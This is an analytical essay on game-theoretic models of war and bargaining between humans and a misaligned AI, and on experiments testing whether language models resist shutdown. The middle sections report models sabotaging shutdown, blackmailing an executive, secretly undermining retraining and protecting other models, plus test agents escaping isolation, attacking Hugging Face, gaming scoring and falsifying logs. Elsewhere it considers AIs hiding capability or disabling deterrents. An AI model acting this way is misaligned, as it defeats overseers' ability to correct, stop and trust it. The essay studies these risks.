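Salib and Goldstein expect any attack to aim for permanent victory. If an AI killed only the chief executive who was trying to shut it down, many other people would come after it. If people disabled the AI only for a while, it might come back and retaliate. Each side therefore has a reason to make sure the other can't recover.

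Their payoffs are as follows, where higher numbers are better.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, so it is the AI's dominant strategy, and the same reasoning applies to humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back.

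Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers don't matter, only their order, which comes from four assumptions:

1. A successful attacker gains the resources that the other side would have used.
2. Attacks are costly. They use up weapons, destroy things the attacker wanted and may provoke a counterattack.
3. It is better to attack than to be attacked and have to defend.
4. When both sides attack, they destroy more than when only one does.

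Attacking is the dominant strategy only if it beats holding back whether or not the enemy attacks. It is fairly easy to accept that an AI would rather fight than let people shut it down. But it is more doubtful that the AI would do better by attacking peaceful humans (5,000) than by leaving them alone (3,000). That is true only if the AI would gain more under the first assumption than it would lose under the second.

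An AI that still needed people to run its power stations might gain much less than 5,000 by attacking them. And if the AI got 5,000 for winning and nothing for losing, it would need a better than 60% chance of winning for an attack on peaceful humans to be worth more than 3,000.

Treating humans as one player is also a problem. A company would suffer only a small share of the harm from a war, so it might try to shut down an AI that humanity as a whole would do better to leave alone. The AI might then have good reason to expect an attack even if most people wanted peace. This makes conflict more likely than the table suggests, but it also means governments could reduce the danger by making it harder for one company to start a fight.

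### Fear or gain

Saklakov also has a two-player version of his model, in which humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. He concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose something by fighting. If it wouldn't, people would realize this and shut it down.

However, when he calculates what the AI would gain by fighting, he assumes the same risk of shutdown as before, even if people have chosen to trust it. If trusting it means never shutting it down, the risk is zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cooperating is then worth $100r$ and attacking $99r - C$. The AI prefers peace even if $C = 0$ and it doesn't care about people at all. With this change, the model is an assurance game, and trust can keep the peace.

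The result differs from Salib and Goldstein's because the two models give the AI different reasons to fight. Saklakov's AI earns the same $r$ in each step after an attack as it did before. It gains only safety, so reassuring it that it has nothing to fear could prevent an attack. Salib and Goldstein's AI also gains resources that people were using, so it would attack even if it knew that those people were harmless.

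We can turn Salib and Goldstein's table into an assurance game by changing one payoff on each side. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the fighting destroys too much. The AI now does better by holding back if humans hold back, though it still does better by attacking if they attack. Peace and war are both equilibria, and the AI's choice depends on what it expects humans to do.

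How much trust would it need? Let $T$ be what it gets by attacking peaceful humans, and let $x$ be the chance it gives to a human attack. If $T$ is below 3,000, attacking is better when

$$x > \frac{3000 - T}{4000 - T}$$

If $T$ is 2,500, the AI attacks when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that humans will. If $T$ is 2,900, it attacks when it thinks the chance is more than about 9%. So an assurance game can be nearly as dangerous as a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from attacking is only slightly smaller than the gain from peace, because even a little suspicion leads to war.

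Salib and Goldstein accept that an assurance game could be the right model. They also mention chicken, a game in which fighting is so destructive that each side would rather give way than fight an opponent who is certain to attack. They use the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many situations without law, including ones between humans, and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of a solution, but it isn't evidence that humans and AIs will actually be in a prisoner's dilemma. Even their own proposal, giving AIs contract and property rights, would leave humans and AIs in an assurance game where war was still possible.

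### How precautions can look like threats

Two sides that want only to be safe can still end up fighting. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself tends to make other states less safe. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that states are more likely to cooperate if they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, if peace is valuable and conflict harmful, and if each expects the other to cooperate.

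It is easy to imagine a security dilemma between humans and an AI. People develop a faster way to shut the AI down, in case they ever need it. The AI is now in more danger, so it secretly copies itself onto servers elsewhere. When people discover the copies, they conclude that the AI is preparing to attack and try to destroy it.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking, and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Both conditions depend on geography and technology. Copies of itself might make an AI safer without making people less safe, but people would find it hard to know that, because the AI would need copies to survive retaliation if it attacked first as well as to survive a shutdown.

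The advantage of striking first could change as the AI spreads. While it runs in one building, people can end the conflict by cutting the power before it reacts. Once it has copies around the world, a surprise attack by humans would probably fail and leave them facing a hostile AI. This gives humans a reason to attack before the AI spreads that far and to hold back afterward. Once it has spread, the AI would have less to fear from waiting, but it might still gain by striking first if it could disable human governments in a single surprise attack.

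### The ability to hit back

Striking first is much less attractive if the other side can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a preprint about rivals racing to build AGI, includes a formula for the nuclear case. Let $s$ be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, $H$ the harm from retaliation if it doesn't, and $I$ a fixed cost of striking. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

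$$\frac{I + (1-s)H}{s}$$

Suppose that $I$ is 1 and $H$ is 10. If the strike is certain to work, any prize worth more than 1 justifies it. If it is 90% likely to work, the prize must be worth more than about 2.2. At 50% it must be worth more than 12, and at 10% more than 100. So a modest chance of retaliation can deter an attack when the prize is modest, but not when it is enormous.

The preprint argues that retaliation would not restrain rivals in a race to AGI, because the first to reach it would completely dominate everyone else. A superintelligent AI might be able to dominate people in the same way. If it could be certain of disarming them, $s$ would be 1 and the threat of retaliation would no longer matter.

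Salib and Goldstein think that people could stay dangerous enough to deter many AIs. They point out that even an off switch that works only some of the time makes attacking a serious risk for an AI. People could also threaten the resources that the AI hopes to seize, for example by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might hurt the AI badly while doing much less harm to people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

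Such a system would deter an AI only if the AI knew about it, and a superintelligent AI that knew about it would try to disable it before attacking. The system would therefore have to be very hard to sabotage. People might be able to build one that was secure against a moderately powerful AI, but it is hard to be confident that anything they built would be secure against a much more capable one.

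An off switch could also give the AI more to fear. Suppose that, in Saklakov's example, a new switch cuts the AI's chance of winning from 100% to 50%. If the risk of shutdown stays at 1% per step, the AI no longer gains by attacking. But if people become more willing to shut the AI down because they have the switch, and the risk rises to 3%, cooperating is worth only about $25r$, while an attack is worth $49.5r$ minus its cost. The AI may then be better off attacking.

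People would therefore be safer with a switch that they could use only after an attack. The system for crippling chip production comes closer to this than an ordinary off switch, because using it would cut off people's own supply of advanced chips, so they would have little reason to use it unprovoked. They might still threaten a peaceful AI with it to make the AI do what they wanted.

### Knowing what the other side intends

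In an assurance game, peace depends on what each side believes about the other. Saklakov notes that people might shut down a peaceful AI if they weren't sure it was peaceful. He also argues that checking an AI's incentives could be extremely hard, because it may require finding the best strategy in a very complicated situation, and there are proofs that such problems can be intractable. Those proofs concern the worst cases, so people might still be able to check an AI designed to make its incentives easy to examine.

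People might not learn much from watching how the AI behaves either. Suppose they think an AI is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. Suppose also that a peaceful AI always behaves well, and that a hostile one that is still weak behaves well 95% of the time because it is waiting until it can win. After seeing good behaviour, people should raise their estimate that the AI is peaceful from 50% to only about 51%.

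*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a similar problem between states. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage through powerful AI, and another must decide whether to attack before that happens. The stronger state would like to show that it won't abuse its advantage, so it needs a signal that an aggressive state would be less willing to give. A promise is not enough, because an aggressive state would make the same promise. An AI might, for example, let people limit its access to computing power while it was still growing. This would be more convincing than good behaviour because a hostile AI would have more to lose by it, though it might still accept the limits if it had found a way around them.

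People also have to convince the AI of their intentions, which at present are not reassuring. AI companies openly replace their old models, so a misaligned AI that learned of this would have good evidence that people would shut it down too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could send a costly signal by giving AIs some legal rights while the AIs were still weak. Companies could otherwise keep everything such AIs produced, so giving up part of it would be some evidence that they meant to cooperate.

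Bengio and colleagues mention a more direct way to find out what an AI intends, which is to make it believe that its developers are about to replace it and see whether it tries to escape. They warn that this would need extreme care and an isolated computer. If AIs knew that developers ran such tests, they might hesitate to attack when faced with a real threat of replacement, since it could be a test. But they would also have less reason to believe people who promised not to replace them.

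## Do present AI systems act against people who could stop or replace them?

Since 2025, researchers have run many tests in which a language model is given information that someone is about to shut it down or replace it. Some models interfered with the shutdown, and some threatened the person responsible. Newer models do so much less often, at least in these tests. Researchers disagree about why the older models resisted, and the reason matters for predicting what a more capable AI would do. A model that resists only so that it can finish a task would have no reason to resist after finishing, unless it also had the goal of continuing to run.

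### The 2025 experiments

Palisade Research, an independent research lab, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would start a program that shut it down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged that program in 79 of 100 early runs, and in 7 of 100 even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

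Palisade then ran a larger study of thirteen models, with more than 100,000 trials according to *Existential Indifference* (2026). Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time without an instruction to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

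Published accounts disagree about how often Grok 4 resisted shutdown when Palisade told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad gives 2%, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives 97%, up from 93%. The difference probably comes from where Palisade put the instruction, since it tried both the user's message and the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. If so, a small change in the set-up took the same model from almost always complying to almost always resisting.

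In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave sixteen models, from Anthropic and other companies, an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. In one version, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail rates reached 96%, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), and were higher when a model treated the situation as real in its written reasoning. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

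These rates are high partly because the researchers designed the scenarios to produce the behaviour. In an earlier version with Claude Opus 4, described by Fortune (2025), the model's only realistic options were to accept replacement or resort to blackmail. When a researcher named Gomez gave ten models a way to raise their concerns with someone outside the conflict, the blackmail rate fell from 39% to about 1%. Anthropic said it hadn't seen models behave this way in real use.

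### Why did the models resist?

This behavior has at least four possible explanations. A model may be protecting itself. It may be trying to finish its task, which a shutdown would interrupt. Two of its instructions may conflict, with no clear priority between them. Or it may be playing a role, because a test with an AI facing shutdown and an executive's affair resembles a science fiction story in which the AI fights back.

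These explanations lead to different predictions. A model that is protecting itself should resist shutdown even after its task is over, and resist harder if the shutdown is permanent. A model that resists in order to finish its task should comply once it has finished. One that is confused about which instruction comes first should comply once somebody tells it. If a model is playing a part, changing details of the story should change what it does.

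Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested several of these predictions in a close copy of Palisade's experiment, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than the maths | 100% |
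| The same, and a newer model will replace it after they wipe it | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

The 7% covers only the runs in which Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. Anything else counted as a failure, including attempts to save its work or hand in its answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs of each.

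Gemini's written reasoning supports the same interpretation. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In a third of the failures without advance warning, and 89% of those with it, Gemini also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. They accepted that a mild preference for survival could still exist, but thought this experiment was too noisy to reveal one.

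The experiment was also a weak test of whether permanence matters. The researchers told Gemini about the wiping only alongside the clear instruction that already produced perfect compliance, so a mild tendency toward self-protection would probably not have shown up. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. This is some evidence of self-protection, but the models may have resisted because never running again would also keep them from finishing their task.

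A reader commenting on the reanalysis objected that resisting a shutdown to finish a task is exactly the instrumental reasoning that worries people. Clearer instructions may outweigh this reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful action that might help an AI achieve a goal. One of the researchers replied that a model might resist because of its particular task, even if training has not given it a general tendency to preserve itself.

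Both could be right. Omohundro's chess robot also resists only for the sake of its task, but that task never ends, while Gemini's ended when it submitted its answers. This suggests that an AI's resistance depends a good deal on how long its goals last and how much weight it gives them.

*SchemeArena* (2026) varied pressure and goals separately and found that an explicit long-term goal was the main cause of scheming, the covert pursuit of an objective. With such a goal, four older models schemed in 74% to 81% of tests. A different team at Google DeepMind found that scheming and sabotage almost disappeared when the prompt didn't stress the importance of a goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Businesses almost never stress a goal this way in their prompts, so present models are less likely to resist in ordinary use than in the tests.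 This may change as people give them longer projects.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate self-interest in another way. They asked 23 models whether an organization should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The performance figures didn't change, so a model that judged only by them should have given the same answer both times. Most models favoured their assigned system in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

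This could be self-preservation, but a model that argued for whatever side it was given would produce the same pattern. Models cast as the proposed replacement also argued for themselves, though they weren't yet running and had no position to protect. The bias also shrank when models had more time to reason. In one pair of related models, it was 77% for the version that answered directly and 33% for the one that reasoned first. If the models had been working out how to survive, more reasoning should have helped them, unless it also helped them hide what they were doing.

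The best evidence that models were playing a part comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very few tasks in which the model used tools. They think the model had learned too little about how to behave in the blackmail scenario, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the name doesn't change how threatening a shutdown is.

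Kutasov and colleagues also reduced the blackmail rate in one experimental model from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. This fits their explanation, but the training might also weaken a real desire to survive, so the change of name is better evidence. A model playing a role could still do real harm if someone gave it real tools.

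Some behaviour doesn't fit any of these explanations well. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if their earlier interactions had gone well. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Fortune that the prompts hadn't stressed the importance of finishing a task. Saving another model doesn't directly protect the one that does it. Gemini may have been imitating human loyalty, but that is a guess.

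### What newer models do

According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the company's original blackmail test. The score is weaker evidence for some of these models, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

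They also found that training a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI resisted, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical problems, worked just as well, and its effect was more likely to carry over to new situations.

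Newer models aren't always better behaved. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 did, but is less well aligned than recent models in the company's more capable Opus and Mythos classes.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether models stop when told to, *ShutdownMod*. They took records of AI systems doing programming work, inserted a shutdown request at different points, and measured how seven models responded in 63,000 tests. The models could check whether each request really came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never failed in more than 0.3% of tests.

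The researchers also ran smaller tests without a way to check requests, and planted fake requests in files that the models had to read. The table gives only their results for tasks on a computer's command line.

| Model | Didn't comply when it could check the request | Didn't comply when it couldn't | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
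| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop that it couldn't check, but this is less alarming given that it was also very hard to stop with a fake request. A stranger could easily disable an AI that stopped whenever it read an instruction to stop. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be ordinary caution about who is giving the order.

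Caution can't explain all the failures, because in records of real developers' work, about 61% came after the model had verified that the request was genuine. Models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When told that they had almost used up their budget and must stop, some hurried to complete the work. Models were most likely to comply when the message said that somebody had cancelled the task, which left them nothing to finish. This supports the explanation that they kept going to finish the task, although the cancellation message also didn't mention terminating the model.

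Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. In one of their scenarios, an AI assistant works for a research team that is about to train a model in a way that removes part of its ability to report on itself. The assistant has objected on welfare grounds, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. The results show that a 2026 model can work secretly against people who plan to retrain an AI, even if it no longer blackmails anyone. They don't show that Gemini is worse in general, because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini.

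### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack had little to do with shutdown. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and 700 took part in the attack.

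According to an early account reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR and the safety group Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices, and METR judged in August that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

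The agents attacked Hugging Face because its systems were useful to them. The company's employees weren't threatening the agents, and the attack didn't make the agents any safer. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong noted that the agents rarely seemed to try to avoid detection by humans. Some agents also persuaded others with little budget left to take risks for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running. At least one agent refused to join because it recognized the attack as malicious.

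The investigators had to infer these motives mostly from what the agents wrote, and they found that the agents had falsified some of the transcripts. The investigators had six days on site and focused on one week of activity. They couldn't question the model mainly responsible, and they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the records. Even so, the agents spent days working on the scoring system, which is strong evidence that they cared about their scores. Fear of what people might do to them would explain that work much less well.

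### What the tests can say about a superintelligent AI

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the model mainly responsible and restricted access to it. Developers can still do the same to the models in all these experiments, which limits what we can learn from the results. A hostile but still weak AI would have reason to behave well, so compliance is poor evidence of good goals. An AI that resists shutdown in a simple test, where its developers can see everything it does, may just be bad at strategy.

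Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". They warn that this rating reflects the quality of the evidence and should not be taken as an estimate of how likely the danger is. They found no strong grounds in any of the studies for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

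Biyani and colleagues point out that an AI could pass their test perfectly by manipulating its operators into never asking it to stop. Their tests also gave the models goals through instructions, so they provide little evidence about goals an AI might have acquired in training, which matter most if it is misaligned. Thorstad notes that Palisade's models had no opportunity to cause serious harm. An AI might refuse to stop in the middle of a maths problem but stop if carrying on would kill people, provided it cared about them at all.

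Low rates of resistance are only partly reassuring. If a model resists in an average of one run per thousand, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding no resistance at all. Developers can notice and correct a failure that rare in a model they can switch off, but a superintelligent AI might need to succeed only once.

The experiments show that training can unintentionally produce systems that work against their operators, and that better training can make this much rarer. They can't show how an AI would behave if it had good reason to think it would win. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour, because a test in which the AI could really escape would itself be dangerous. A simulation would be safer, but the AI would have to believe it was real, and it would be better than its testers at working out whether it was.

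## Could humans and a misaligned AI reach an agreement that keeps both safe?

Even an AI that expected to win a war against humans might prefer a deal, because fighting would destroy some of what it hoped to win. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war between states is destructive, there should usually be a peaceful division of what they want that leaves both better off than fighting. A theory of war then has to explain why states sometimes fail to agree on one. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies this bargaining model to humans and AI.

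He has in mind AI with roughly human abilities, which could be a single agent, a swarm of copies or a group of different systems acting together. He doesn't think the model is much use for understanding an AI dramatically stronger than humanity, just as it isn't much use for understanding people who step on anthills. For a superintelligent AI, the model applies mainly while conflict with humans would still be risky.

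### What a deal could look like

Suppose humans and an AI both want the same resources, worth 1 in total. The AI would have a 0.6 chance of winning a war over them, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. The AI can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and humans can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 and leaves humans the rest.

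More generally, let $p$ be the AI's chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_H$ be what the war would cost the AI and humans. Both sides prefer peace if the AI's share $s$ satisfies

$$p - c_A < s < p + c_H$$

The range of possible deals is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources and the winner takes what is left. If that fraction is a fifth and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% of the resources from war, and they can bargain over the other 20%.

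A deal that both sides prefer to war can still be terrible for humans. If the AI had a 0.95 chance of winning, it would demand at least 0.85 of the resources. Humans' 0.05 chance of winning would be worth less than the 0.1 that war would cost them, so in principle they should give up everything rather than fight. But people need some land, food and energy to stay alive. If they needed 0.2 of the resources, the AI would not accept any deal that they could survive.

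### Disagreeing about who would win

So far both sides have agreed on the AI's chance of winning. Suppose instead that the AI thinks its chance is 0.8, so it demands at least 0.7, while humans think it is 0.5, so they will concede at most 0.6. They can't agree, although some deal would have left both better off whichever estimate was right. In this example, bargaining fails whenever the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 0.2.

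Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are unusually likely to disagree in this way. AI abilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how likely an AI is to win a war. Nobody has fought such a war before, and some familiar weapons, such as biological ones, might have no effect on an AI. Even an AI's developers have little insight into how it reaches its decisions, and it may behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those it was tested in.

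Humans and AIs could fail to reach a deal because they may analyse evidence very differently and each side has a reason to bluff. Uncertainty alone wouldn't prevent a deal, since two equally unsure sides could still arrive at the same estimate of the AI's chance of winning. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that an AI could only be obedient. If they put its chance of winning at zero, they would concede at most 0.1 to an AI demanding 0.5.

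A superintelligent AI would probably estimate its chances better than humans could, but it might struggle to convince them. If it demonstrated a weapon, people might develop a defence. And if it expected to be much stronger later, it might prefer to seem weak.

Goldstein proposes war games that include AI systems, better tests of the abilities that matter in a war, more research into how these systems work, and AI that analyses data in ways similar to human reasoning. These measures would help if humans were underestimating the AI. But an accurate test might show that the AI was about to overtake them, which would give them a reason to attack while they could.

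### When the AI is getting stronger

Now suppose that the two sides divide the same resources in every period, and that each values a period at 0.9 times the one before. Receiving 1 in every period forever is then worth 10. The effects of a war are permanent, so if humans fight now, they expect 0.3 in every period, which is worth 3.0 in total.

Suppose also that the AI's chance of winning will jump from 0.6 to 0.95 in the next period and stay there. The most that humans could get from peace is everything now and 0.15 in each later period, because the AI will then be able to get 0.85 by fighting. To humans, this is worth

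$$1 + 0.15 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 1 + 0.15 \times 9 = 2.35$$

Humans do better by attacking now, even though they will probably lose.

Both sides would gain if the AI could make a promise that humans believed. Suppose the AI let humans have everything now and promised them a quarter of the resources in every later period. Peace would be worth 3.25 to humans and 6.75 to the AI, compared with 3.0 and 5.0 from war. But once the AI was stronger, it could get 0.85 per period by fighting and only 0.75 by keeping its promise. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust the promise. This commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

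Humans may be most dangerous to an AI when they can still hurt it but expect to lose that ability soon, because the side that is growing weaker has a reason to strike early. Goldstein points out that the AI might anticipate this and attack first. It might also hide how fast it was improving. If the AI's chance of winning had already reached 0.9, a war would be worth nothing to humans, and they would no longer have this reason to attack.

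States have acted on similar reasoning. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects AI to gain strength more suddenly than states usually do. Developers can make it more capable by using more data and computing power, and it may acquire some abilities abruptly. AI systems may also help design better AI systems, which would speed up progress.

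A slower shift in power makes war less likely, but it doesn't protect humans from losing most of what they had. Goldstein cites a 1996 argument by Fearon that bargaining may reliably prevent war when power shifts continuously, and the example supports it. If the AI's chance of winning rose by 0.05 in each period, reaching 0.95 after seven periods, peace could be worth up to 5.0 to humans. They would no longer have a reason to attack at the start, but they would still end up with at most 0.15 per period.

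This is a good argument for Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AI abilities grow and to prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems. A limit on how strong the AI eventually becomes would help too. In the example, a deal is still possible after a sudden jump if the AI's chance of winning stays below about 0.88. But somebody would have to enforce the limit on competing companies and governments, and on an AI that could achieve more of its goals by exceeding it.

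Some deals would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, and humans could then demand more of it. If humans instead let the AI improve itself, it could demand more of them. Goldstein compares these cases to a dispute over the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a small improvement would give the AI a little more power. This seems too pessimistic, since in the example humans can tolerate small gains if they come slowly.

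### No shared rules for limiting a war

Enemies often limit a war even after it has started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they do this by settling on limits that both sides can easily recognize, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. He called these focal points. They can work without any discussion. For example, people who have to pick the same positive number without talking tend to pick 1.

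Goldstein models war between humans and AIs as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would trust each other this much, because few of the usual limits on war would apply to both. An AI might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return for it sparing theirs. Its data centres might also be inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing other humans.

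An AI trained on human writing would know about human conventions, so the two sides would have more in common than their physical differences suggest. But the AI would still need a reason to follow those conventions. For example, it would gain nothing from an agreement to protect prisoners if it had no one on its side who could be taken prisoner.

Goldstein suggests deliberately creating similarities, by separating civilian from military AIs or by giving AIs bodies or a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. He also revives a 1955 idea of the physicist Leo Szilard, a published list of the retaliation each military action would bring. The list might match each human city with a particular group of data centres.

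Some of his proposals conflict. An AI state would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also help AIs organize. He wants to make organizing harder by giving AIs varied designs and loyalties to different countries. He also suggests letting AIs take part in democracy, either as citizens of existing states or in a democratic state of their own, because democracies almost never fight one another. Within a human state, this would require a new way of counting votes, since an AI that could copy itself a million times might otherwise have a million votes.

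### Why a right to exist would not be enough

Salib and Goldstein look for a solution in private law. Threats of punishment can't deter an AI that already expects people to delete it, but offering it something might. The obvious offer is a right not to be shut down, deleted or retrained without good reason.

Under such a right, humans could still make the AI work for them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that when humans exploit an obedient AI, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting humans who were exploiting it, and humans keep exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. This peace is strange because if humans did leave the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

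The right is also fragile because it depends on the size of the payoffs. In the game without rights, humans get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI. The right transfers some of that to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI. Both conditions are easy to meet if the total is 5,000, but impossible if it is 3,999. Because nobody knows the real payoffs, humans and the AI could not rely on the right to keep the peace.

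The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right. Everything the right gives the AI comes at their expense, so they would be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they thought the AI was becoming more powerful. An AI that expected this would be back in the original game, where attacking is its best strategy.

### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for compensation under tort law when people harm them or their property. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights.

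A contract not to go to war wouldn't work, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein are instead thinking of ordinary deals. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. At present the buyer could take the vaccine and withhold the computing time, and the AI's owner could confiscate any time the AI received or forbid the deal.

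Contract rights would make the buyer pay, and property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. Tort rights would stop people from threatening to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition used the threat of prosecution to take the wealth of Jewish merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there because they couldn't recover loans from debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned.

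In their model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. That is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but humans and AIs can trade repeatedly, while a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. The payoffs become:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

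Without these rights, mutual restraint was worth only 3,000 to each side, so attacking was always better. Trade turns this into an assurance game, in which peace depends on trust. If $V$ is what the AI expects to earn from peaceful trade, it should attack when it thinks the chance of a human attack is greater than

$$\frac{V - 5000}{V - 4000}$$

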